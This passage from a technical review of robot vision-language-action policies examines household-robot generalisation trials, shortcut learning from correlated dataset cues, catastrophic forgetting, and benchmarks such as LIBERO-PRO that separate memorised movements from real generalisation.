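| No data from stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 31 | 33 |

Training on web data made almost no difference to cleaning but a 20-point difference with unfamiliar objects. Most of that gap seems to come from the model without web data choosing the wrong object. Assuming every success was also counted as following the instruction, this model finished about 93% of the attempts in which it chose the right object. The share was 73% for the model trained without π0's data from other robots, so those data helped with handling as well as recognition. The company's summary doesn't include the number of attempts behind these rates, so small differences may not mean much.

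Black and colleagues also varied the number of environments in the training data and compared each version with a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. With about 100 training environments, π0.5 did nearly as well as that model. This comparison separates the unfamiliarity of a house from the difficulty of the work. If a robot trained in a house makes about as many mistakes there as one that wasn't, unfamiliarity can't explain most of them.

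The figure of 100 probably understates how many homes the model needs, because all the versions also trained on the other datasets, which include recordings from stationary robots in many more homes. The result also covers only a few kinds of housework, so it doesn't show that 100 homes would be enough for tasks such as repairing a tap.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Helix 2.5 controls a humanoid robot, which has to walk to each object, find room to stand and pick the object up. In September 2026, the chief executive of Figure, the robot's maker, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5 (Adcock, 2026). Figure had trained the previous version, Helix 02, on data from the places where it would work.

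Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, but Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it only on Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday work. Contributors film themselves with an app that people in 108 countries have downloaded. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors have uploaded over 16 million videos, and every 1,000 hours of the data contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments.

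Park (2026) reports in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* that Figure fine-tuned a separate policy for each of the trial's three chores, using data from other places, so the chores were familiar and only the homes and objects were new. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes. The robot used the beds and sofas already there, while Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding.

| Chore | Requirement for success | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
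|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

An attempt failed if the robot didn't finish the chore or a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three per towel. These rules are much stricter than those of Black and colleagues, who averaged over steps. If a robot had the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, that chance would need to be about 94% for it to clear the room 40% of the time. For towels, the equivalent figure is 89%.

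The two policies for each chore had the same design, fine-tuning data and test conditions, and the gap between them is far too large to be due to chance. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind. The trial is therefore good evidence that human video can help a humanoid in new homes.

It is weaker evidence about how much the unfamiliar homes mattered, because some of the 183 failures might also have happened in a house where the robot had practised. The nearest comparison is with Helix 02. Helix 2.5 matched, in the new homes, the success rate Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site, and it did so with half as much fine-tuning data. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, so this comparison, unlike the π0.5 experiment, doesn't isolate the effect of a new home.

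Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and checked the test objects for overlap with the fine-tuning data, first with an AI model and then with human reviewers. The check that Park describes did not cover Index, whose contributors film themselves making beds and folding laundry. Some of the towels in their videos may look much like those in the test.

No test chore made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, 爱范儿 reports, but that could still be many hours of video. Contributors upload about 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about 820 hours. Figure filters the videos and removes near-duplicates, so it uses less than this, but the model may still have seen beds often.

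极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes other criticisms of the result from competitors. Tony Zhao, who helped develop the ACT policy and now runs Sunday Robotics, argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's model, ACT-2, had succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold a single garment, while each of Figure's trials required the robot to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At 99.1% per garment, ACT-2 would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is well above Figure's 62%, but the robots, fabrics and surroundings also differed.

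Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, went further and said the numbers prove that imitation learning can't generalise. This follows only if generalising means succeeding every time in a new place. By that standard, a robot that fails just as often in familiar places would also count as failing to generalise, even though novelty didn't cause its failures. Zhao's objection is stronger, since a household can't rely on a robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished, whatever the reason.

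The homes may not have been typical, as the reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Adcock posted four hours of video from them, but the 420 attempts would have taken about 70 hours if each had run to its time limit. Even though many must have ended sooner, the video probably shows only a selection, so viewers can't use it to check the number of successes.

Figure expects more data to raise the success rate. It pretrained models on one, two, four and eight times a starting amount of Index data, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling. The first three results predicted the fourth very closely. However, prediction error doesn't measure whether the robot completes chores. The trial in the homes compared only a model with Index pretraining and one without it, so it doesn't show how much another doubling would raise the success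 rate.

### GEN-1.5 and the banana

Generalist AI also trains its models from scratch on physical activity. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces as of November 2025. The Robot Report gives a figure of half a million hours for the next model, GEN-1. The company says it pretrained GEN-1.5, which followed in August 2026, for over eight months, but doesn't give the amount of data.

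Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot that can copy a task from one demonstration without changing the model's weights. A person demonstrates the task with hand-held grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, alongside the robot's latest observations, and the robot then attempts the task. Language models can similarly learn a pattern from an example in their prompt.

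Across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. When Generalist instead adjusted the weights in ten small steps, using five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. The company reports standard deviations of 10 and 9 points but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate how precise the averages are.

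The tasks may not have been new to the model, because Generalist chose them without regard to what the pretraining data contained. The company compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The result is therefore stronger evidence that a demonstration can quickly show the robot what to do than that the robot can learn an unfamiliar skill.

In one variation, the images were clearly unfamiliar, because Generalist recorded some demonstrations in a simulator and the pretraining data contained no simulated images or motion. The physical robot could then do the task with objects of different sizes in new positions. The company says this works for a subset of tasks and gives no success rate.

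The banana test was a separate experiment, in which the model's weights did change. Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of demonstrations of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead of the brush, the robot swept the block with the banana. When given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

A simple explanation for the banana is that it is long and easy to grip, so the movement from the demonstrations still works. A policy that ignored the difference between a banana and a brush would behave the same way as one that recognised what both could do. The dustpan is more impressive, because lifting and tipping differ from anything in the fine-tuning data. But Generalist does not report the number of attempts for either, so the clips show that these behaviours can happen, but not how often.

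Generalist says that, to the best of its knowledge, the dustpan substitution was missing from the pretraining data, but it doesn't claim this for any other substitution. It searched written descriptions of 1,891,392 scenes for the most similar activities and found little resemblance. If those scenes covered half a million hours, they would average about 16 minutes each. A description of a cleaning scene that long could easily leave out a few seconds in which someone scooped up crumbs with a dustpan and tipped them into a bowl.

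Watching a random sample wouldn't settle the question either. If reviewers watched n scenes and found no example, the 95% upper limit on the share of such scenes would be roughly 3/n. For 3,000 scenes, that is one in 1,000, or nearly 1,900 of the 1.9 million. Generalist would need to run a targeted search of images and movements as well as text, and show that it reliably finds rare examples already known to be in the data.

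The company would then have to decide what counts as an example. Perhaps nobody in the data swept with a banana, but people may have swept with rulers, cloths and their hands. A search for bananas alone would miss the examples most likely to have helped. A more direct test would be to remove all sweeping with improvised tools from the data and retrain the model, which would be expensive after eight months of pretraining.

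For GEN-0, Generalist AI had different people collect the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, and it ran blind physical comparisons between models. These precautions make the measured benefit of pretraining more credible, but a test object could still have appeared in either dataset.

### Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots

A new robot can be as unfamiliar to a policy as a new object, because its arms look different to the camera and may have different lengths and joints. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026) introduced Dream-1, a model that the company says can control such robots without any data from them.

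Dream-1 is a world action model, a policy that predicts future video together with the robot's actions. An earlier model by the same team, DreamZero, still needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, the team's February 2026 paper, reports that DreamZero generalised to new tasks and places more than twice as well as leading VLAs in physical tests.

The evidence for Dream-1 includes clips from 12 partner sites, including the university KAIST in Seoul, and 18 runs at Dream Labs. Other clips show physical robots new to the model, such as the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot. The company also shows 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation, with up to five "picked rollouts" for each.

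These clips don't show how often Dream-1 succeeds. A caption describes the tasks as ones that Dream-1 "was able to do", so the company evidently selected successes, which it could have done even if the robot failed nine times out of ten.

The tasks include folding a shirt, wiping a counter and hanging a mug on a hook. Dream Labs calls them unseen, but similar tasks are common in robot datasets. To judge the claim, outsiders would need a list of the training tasks and a rule for when two tasks count as the same. For example, folding a placemat might not count as a new task for a model trained to fold towels.

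Dream Labs' main claim is only that Dream-1 works with many, but not all, robots that have two arms and parallel grippers. It calls the results early signs of generalisation to new robots. Physical Intelligence has reported a similar ability in π0.7, a successor to π0.5. It says π0.7 folded laundry on a robot that had no demonstrations of the task.

Anyone with a suitable robot can rent Dream-1 online, from $3 an hour. Outside researchers can therefore test it on objects they choose, count every failure and publish a success rate without relying on the company's clips. But they couldn't tell whether those objects had appeared in the training data unless they made new objects for the test.

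## Why do policies trained on large datasets rely on irrelevant visual cues?

Several robots in the earlier tests acted on the wrong information. OpenVLA-OFT usually picked up the same object regardless of which one the instruction named, and GR00T N1.6 reached for the places where BusyBox's controls had been during training. The imitation loss does not discourage this, because it rewards using any feature that predicts the operator's actions, even if the feature is irrelevant to the task.

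Xing and colleagues argue that irrelevant features often become predictive when researchers pool many small datasets. Suppose one laboratory records a robot picking up mugs with a camera on the left, and another records a robot picking up bowls with a camera on the right. In the combined data, the camera angle predicts the object perfectly. A policy can learn to reach for the mug whenever the image comes from the left camera, without learning what the word "mug" refers to.

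### How combining datasets creates a shortcut

Let u stand for the factors that matter to the task, such as the target's position and the instruction, and v for those that don't, such as the camera viewpoint and the background. A shortcut becomes available when the two are correlated in the training data:

p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)

Xing and colleagues measure this correlation with mutual information, I(u; v), which is the number of bits that v reveals about u. They compare it with the entropy H of each factor, a measure of variety. A factor with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n bits. The normalised version is

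Ī(u; v) = 2 I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

It is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Now take two equally weighted datasets that have no positions or viewpoints in common, and assume that u and v are independent within each one. The position in a randomly chosen demonstration reveals which dataset it came from, and that is worth one bit. The rest of the entropy is the average of the entropies within the two datasets:

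H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] / 2

H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)] / 2

The viewpoint also reveals the dataset but, because of the independence assumption, it reveals nothing more about the position. The mutual information is therefore exactly one bit. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, then

Ī(u; v) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each dataset has four equally likely object positions and two viewpoints, C is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the result is 0.4. If each dataset has one position and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1.

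The raw mutual information between viewpoint and object position is one bit in both cases. In the first case, the viewpoint narrows eight possible positions to four, so the policy still needs other information to find the object. In the second, there are only two possible positions, so the viewpoint alone is enough. More diversity within each dataset therefore weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

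Removing it requires overlap between the datasets. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero when both datasets contain all the same positions and viewpoints, but this is a mistake, because the proportions matter too. Under their own assumptions,

p(u, v) − p(u) p(v) = ¼ [p₁(u) − p₂(u)] [p₁(v) − p₂(v)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions in the two datasets. The correlation disappears only if u or v has the same distribution in both. Suppose both laboratories use mugs, bowls and both cameras, but the first uses mugs 90% of the time and the left camera 90% of the time, while the second uses each only 10% of the time. The overlap is complete, yet the viewpoint still reveals about 0.32 bits about the object.

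A policy may rely on the viewpoint even though the instruction predicts the action at least as well. Xing and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policy learns the more conspicuous difference first. In a simple linear model, the first training update to the viewpoint's weight is proportional to the covariance between the viewpoint and the action. If the viewpoints of the two datasets are t times farther apart, that covariance is roughly t times larger, so the model learns to use the viewpoint sooner. This explanation is plausible but unproven for VLAs, which are not linear models.

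### How separate are the parts of Open X-Embodiment?

To find out whether real robot data look like this, Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of the datasets that make up Open X-Embodiment. They used pretrained models to turn the first image of each demonstration into a list of numbers, then measured the visual diversity of each dataset as

1 / E[exp(−t ‖x − y‖²)]

where x and y represent two randomly chosen images and E is the average over such pairs. The score is low if most images look alike. Every robot dataset scored far below collections of web images, and even DROID was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The size of that gap depends heavily on the formula, however. At the setting used for the main comparison, t = 20, the exponential is about 3,000 times smaller for a pair with a squared distance of 0.5 than for a pair with a squared distance of 0.1.

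The datasets also form separate clusters with little overlap, whereas collections of web images mix. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and only 3.7% of dataset pairs share any task. The real overlap is larger if the researchers counted differently worded instructions as different tasks. The instructions are at least similar in content, but the images differ more than the words do, which by the linear argument would favour visual shortcuts.

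The same problem occurs within some datasets. In one from Berkeley, people changed the background over the months of recording while the robot's tasks also changed, so the background came to predict the task. In the Language Table dataset, by contrast, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so a policy gains nothing by relying on it.

Xing and colleagues then tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates the scenes in BridgeData V2 and RT-1's training data. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from BridgeData V2. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in RT-1's data. The policies evidently didn't follow the instruction, but the test doesn't identify what they relied on, because the two datasets differ in robot, camera, background and objects. The researchers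 acknowledge that they haven't found which specific correlations matter in a dataset this large.

### Breaking the correlation on purpose

Xing and colleagues isolated one cue, camera angle, in a controlled experiment using LIBERO's Spatial suite. They trained policies to move a bowl onto a red plate from different starting positions, each with its own instruction. During training, one group of positions appeared only from one range of camera angles, and the other group only from a different range. At test time, the researchers swapped the ranges. The scene contained only one bowl, so a policy that relied on the camera angle would reach where there was no bowl.

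People watched every attempt and rated it 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The shortcut score is the average of these ratings.

The experiment tested π0, the smaller MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions. When each group covered a narrow range of angles and the ranges were far apart, all three relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut scores and eventually led to some successes. Adding more starting places to each group helped π0 and MiniVLA but not Diffusion Policy.

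More variety sometimes made performance worse. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success rate fell to zero. They chose the camera angles for each model to capture the point where its behaviour changed, so the experiment shows that fragmentation can cause shortcuts, but not how often it does so in ordinary datasets.

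The team repeated the test with π0 on a physical arm. A tissue bag and a snack bag were both present in every demonstration. The robot put the tissue bag on a plate in the 20 demonstrations recorded with the left camera, and it put the snack bag on the plate in the 20 recorded with the right camera. The table shows what happened when the researchers swapped the cameras.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success (%) |
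|---|---|---|
| Each bag from one camera only | 0.60 | 20 |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75 |
| With generated images of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 55 |

The researchers ran ten attempts per condition, so the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance, but the benefit of the third object is much too large for that.

Adding the third object weakened the correlation between viewpoint and target but didn't remove it. If the object made up half of the demonstrations from each camera, the viewpoint still carried half a bit of information about the target, down from one bit. But each viewpoint now appeared with two tasks, so π0 could no longer choose the right action from the viewpoint alone and had to use the instruction.

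The generated images in the last row are an example of data augmentation, which alters existing demonstrations instead of collecting new ones. In another test, Xing and colleagues recorded a banana from the left on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon from the right on a bare table. Software then cut the fruit out of each image, filled in the background and pasted in the other fruit. This reduced π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot. A similar procedure in SimplerEnv reduced it only from 1.0 to 0.68. The researchers measured shortcut behaviour rather than task success in these tests because the edited images were imperfect.

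*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) points out that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise a policy's success rate without removing its shortcuts. The paper also describes shortcuts that aren't visual. For example, a familiar noun in an instruction can trigger the action that accompanied it in training, even when the verb is different.

### Some models resist the same cue

Two other groups have reproduced the viewpoint result. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary VLA on tasks that were each shown from only one side. When the sides were swapped, the model never completed the requested task and had a shortcut score of 0.73, so it was mostly doing the wrong task rather than just struggling with an unfamiliar view.

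*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) compared more models and added a test in which the background colour predicted whether a block belonged on the left or the right. The table shows results in per cent after the researchers swapped the cue. The shortcut rate is the share of trials in which the robot attempted the task associated with the cue.

| Model | Viewpoint: shortcut rate | Viewpoint: success | Background: shortcut rate | Background: success |
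|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 17 | 4 | 100 | 0 |

The dataset can't be the only cause, because all these models learned from the same demonstrations and SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0, never took the shortcut. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with others usually made it more susceptible, and the replacement with the best general benchmark scores did poorly. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it completed only 5% of the block tasks after the swap, compared with 98% with familiar backgrounds.

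Gerigk and colleagues looked for where the cue takes effect by blocking the action module's access to the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. They then checked whether the model's internal state moved closer to the requested task or to the task associated with the cue. In the early layers, visual information pushed every model they examined towards the cue's task. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in more susceptible models the instruction corrected it only weakly or pushed the model towards the cue's task.

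Researchers tested a version of SmolVLA with a different vision-language model on a physical robot that had to move a cup to the left or right. When only the cup's colour had predicted the side in training, swapping the colours made the robot attempt the wrong task in 17.5% of trials. When a blue towel in the background had also predicted the side, the robot attempted the wrong task every time. The researchers trained only one copy of the model for each test, so the exact rates are uncertain.

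### What happens when a policy gets no instructions?

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, approach the problem through the instruction ℓ instead of the irrelevant cue. Given an image o, the instruction can provide only a limited amount of information about the action a:

I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

If a scene fits four equally likely instructions, the instruction can add at most two bits of information about what to do. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, the instruction adds no information in those scenes, and a policy gains nothing during training by using it.

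The researchers trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and compared its success rates with those of the same design trained normally.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated household tasks | 47.8 | 44.7 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

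In LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of objects fits ten tasks, and the policy without instructions did about as well as guessing among them. In the other LIBERO suites, the scene usually identifies the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six VLA designs. Visual context largely determined the action, and language mattered only when the scene was ambiguous.

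For the SimplerEnv test, the models learned from real demonstrations in BridgeData V2 and RT-1's dataset. The training loss was 0.13 for the model without instructions and 0.08 for the model with them, which Lian and colleagues consider comparable. They conclude that the model without instructions learned visual shortcuts that fitted the training data but failed in the simulator.

The failure has other possible explanations. A loss of 0.13 is more than 60% higher than 0.08. The loss is also averaged over all time steps, while the instruction may matter most at a few of them, such as when the arm starts moving towards one object rather than another. A policy could therefore predict most movements well and still choose the wrong object almost every time. Small errors can also accumulate during execution, as they do in imitation learning generally.

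The change from real to simulated images probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the model with instructions succeeded in 55.2% of attempts despite the same change. The most useful missing test would run the model without instructions in scenes like those it was trained on. If it failed there too, the unfamiliar simulator would not be the main problem.

The result also doesn't show that normal training on these data produces a policy that ignores language, since such a policy should have done as badly as the one without instructions. The RoboCasa result is more compatible with that claim, but it shows only that the instructions were hardly needed, not that the normally trained model ignored them. A more direct test is to change the instruction given to a normally trained policy, as Fei and colleagues did with OpenVLA-OFT.

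### Losing knowledge from the web

A VLA could also depend on a tablecloth or a camera angle because robot training has damaged its ability to connect words with images, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute this forgetting to the mismatch between the web data used in pretraining and the robot data used afterwards. On this view, narrow robot data can both create shortcuts and overwrite knowledge that would have helped the policy avoid them.

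*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built on. The vision-language model had to say where a board with a certain symbol was, and OpenVLA had to put a carrot on that board.

| What identified the board | Original model | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 |
| Arrow direction | 47 | 26 |
| Weather symbol | 62 | 32 |
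| Public information sign | 62 | 24 |

The movement was the same in every category, so poor motor control can't explain why OpenVLA did worse with signs but not with colours. The researchers suggest that it kept its knowledge of colours because colours appear in robot data and help with the tasks.

Training on robot data can make a model seem to forget more than it has. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot data alone reduced a vision-language model's score on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in images, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would give a much higher score, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Kachaev's team instead trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal image features to recognise 100 kinds of object. Further fine-tuning of OpenVLA lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.9% to 77.5%.

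A model may retain knowledge that doesn't influence the robot's actions. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) had seven VLAs answer 1,720 two-choice questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures. Information about the right answer was strongest in the networks' middle layers and weaker in the upper ones, so a wrong choice doesn't prove that the model has lost that information.

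### Protecting that knowledge during robot training

π0 adds an action module with random initial weights to a pretrained vision-language model. During training, the module's errors also change the pretrained model's weights. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as one way that training can disrupt what the model learned from the web.

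Knowledge insulation prevents these changes. The action module can use the pretrained model's internal features, but its training errors update only its own weights. The pretrained model learns separately to predict robot actions as discrete symbols and continues to train on web data.

In one test, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated model did as instructed. Insulation also improved instruction following when the robot had to put household items in a drawer in an unfamiliar place. But when the training included web data, a version without insulation also followed instructions well. The web data were especially important for choosing unfamiliar objects, which agrees with the results for π0.5. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) calls this the clearest controlled evidence on the subject, but describes the evidence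 that web knowledge survives robot training as thin.

Driess and colleagues found that freezing the pretrained model's weights instead of training them led to 0% performance, because the model's features lacked information that the robot needed.

The policy *OTTER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does work with frozen weights. It starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. OTTER compares each word of the instruction with each patch of the image and passes mainly the matching patches to a separate network, which learns the movements. The table gives success rates in per cent on a physical arm after training on 724 pick-and-place demonstrations. The unseen tasks involved new objects or new combinations of objects and destinations.

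| Version | Trained tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP, patches selected by the instruction | 68 | 62 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, patches selected by the instruction | 26 | 15 |
| Frozen CLIP, image and text passed on separately | 29 | 4 |
| Image encoder trained from scratch | 17 | 11 |

Fine-tuning CLIP greatly reduced success on unseen tasks, as expected if fine-tuning makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining. But it also reduced success on the trained tasks, so the harm wasn't limited to generalisation. Freezing CLIP alone doesn't explain OTTER's results, because the frozen version without patch selection almost always failed on unseen tasks.

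Changing the pretrained weights isn't always harmful. A version of π0-FAST trained on DROID succeeded in 61% of the same unseen tasks, even though its vision-language model was fine-tuned. However, it was trained on far more robot data than OTTER, and those data may have included some of the "unseen" objects.

Keeping a model from forgetting its earlier training doesn't stop it from learning shortcuts. Driess and colleagues say that their insulated model still sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. SmolVLA is a more direct test because its vision-language model normally stays frozen during robot training, so it can't forget anything. Without pretraining on other robot data, SmolVLA still followed the background colour in every swapped attempt in the block test.

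## How can generalisation be told apart from memorised patterns?

A policy that replays a memorised movement can get the same score as one that has learned the task, as long as that movement still works in the test. To tell them apart, researchers need to change something that the two would respond to differently. The table gives the expected behaviour of each policy after training to put a can of soup in a basket.

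| Test | Policy that replays a memorised movement | Policy that uses the scene and the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The can has a new colour | succeeds | succeeds |
| The can is in a new place | reaches for the old place | reaches for the new place |
| A bottle stands where the can was | puts the bottle in the basket | looks for the can or stops |
| There is no can | closes the gripper on air | looks for the can or stops |
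| The instruction names another object in the scene | puts the can in the basket | puts the other object in the basket |
| The instruction is nonsense | puts the can in the basket | stops, or guesses from the scene |

A policy that puts a recoloured can in the basket may have generalised, or it may be repeating a memorised pattern. Changing the instruction to name another object helps tell these apart, because a policy that still puts the can in the basket has done the wrong task.

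The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

P(result | memorising policy) / P(result | generalising policy)

Suppose that after a can is moved, a memorising policy would reach for its old place in 90% of attempts and a generalising one in 5%. This behaviour is then 18 times as probable if the robot has memorised the movement. Suppose also that, after a nonsense instruction, the memorising policy would do the usual task 95% of the time and the generalising one, guessing from the scene, 70% of the time. Doing the usual task is then only about 1.4 times as probable under memorisation, so it is much weaker evidence of it. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real tests.

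### Moved, replaced and missing objects

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made most of these changes to LIBERO, whose test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes. They tested versions of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 trained on LIBERO. In one example, they put alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, and the robot grasped the soup as if it were the dressing. In others, they removed the target or replaced the instruction with meaningless text, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

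The project's web page, *LIBERO PRO*, gives success rates for each of the 40 tasks, based on 50 attempts per task. These are the averages across tasks, in per cent:

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Colour, appearance or size of objects | 96 | 90 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 41 | 52 |
| Positions of objects | 0 | under 1 | 21 |
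| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new tasks use only objects and actions from the training set. Success collapsed when objects moved more than about 0.2 units, or 0.4 for π0.5. These distances are 20 and 40 centimetres if the units are metres, as is usual in such simulators.

π0.5's average of 21% with new positions combines two very different outcomes. It succeeded at most 2% of the time on 28 tasks and at least 88% of the time on seven. For example, it put the bowl in the top drawer in 94% of attempts but never put it on the plate, the stove or the cabinet. If π0.5 could only replay movements, it should have failed at the drawer task too, unless the new position happened to suit a movement it had practised. The success rate doesn't settle this, but a recording of where the arm went might.

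Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on the original benchmark largely reflect rote memorisation. Their results for new positions and new tasks support this well. They attribute the high scores with recoloured objects and reworded instructions mostly to overfitting, but these scores are not evidence either way, because a competent policy would score just as highly.

The results with nonsense instructions and missing objects are also weaker evidence than they look. In many LIBERO scenes, the policy has only ever seen one task, so doing that task is a sensible response to an unreadable instruction. The demonstrations also always show a robot completing its task, so the policy has no example of stopping because an object is missing. The same applies to instructions not to act, as in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, where π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 attempts after being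 told not to.

The lower scores in new surroundings are evidence against the simplest memorisation explanation, that the policy replays one path regardless of what it sees. Such a policy would do worse in a new room only if something physical had also changed, such as the height of the table. The images must therefore affect the movement. The results fit better with a policy that uses the whole scene to select a familiar movement.

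They also apply only to these versions of the models. LIBERO's demonstrations hardly vary an object's position within a task, so a policy can do well in training without learning to locate the object. In the MESA benchmark, which used different training data, π0.5 succeeded in 69% of one-armed attempts with new positions.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

A fairer way to test whether a policy uses language is to give the robot a sensible instruction that it could carry out in a familiar scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 50 such tasks from LIBERO scenes as a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, for "counterfactual". The table shows how often, in per cent, the gripper touched the requested object, the robot completed the requested task, and the robot did the scene's original task instead.

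| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column shows that the robots could usually do something useful in the scene but did the wrong thing, so the difficulty of the new tasks probably isn't the only reason for the low scores on the requested task. When the researchers removed the original target from one set of scenes, average success at the requested tasks rose from 20% to 40%. Having less clutter in the scene may have helped too, but the familiar object was evidently attracting the robot.

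The team also removed the instruction. On LIBERO's Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of attempts, compared with 56.6% for π0.5 and 26.8% for π0. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, no model succeeded in much more than 10% of attempts. π0 therefore depends on having an instruction even where the scene determines the task. This doesn't prove that π0 uses the instruction's meaning, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input that could disrupt the policy.

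In one physical test, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations with a cup, then asked for a cube or a basketball, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. The robot succeeded in five of ten attempts with the cube and six of ten with the basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, it followed the familiar task instead. In an ordinary success rate, these four attempts would count as failures with an unfamiliar object, although the robot may have been able to handle the cube.

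### A policy made from stored demonstrations

Another approach is to build a policy that can only reuse its training data and see how well it does. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) did this for LIBERO. "kNN" stands for k-nearest neighbours, a method that finds the k stored examples most similar to the current one.

They first stored every second frame from 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 frames in total, along with the action chunk that followed each one. ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network that they did not train on any robot data, turned each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding.

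At test time, the program creates an embedding of the current camera images in the same way. It then calculates the distance d to every stored frame, a weighted sum of the differences in the images, the instruction, the robot's joint positions, the time since the start and the recent history. It selects the k nearest frames, taking no more than one from any demonstration, and gives each a weight by a softmax:

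αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / τ)

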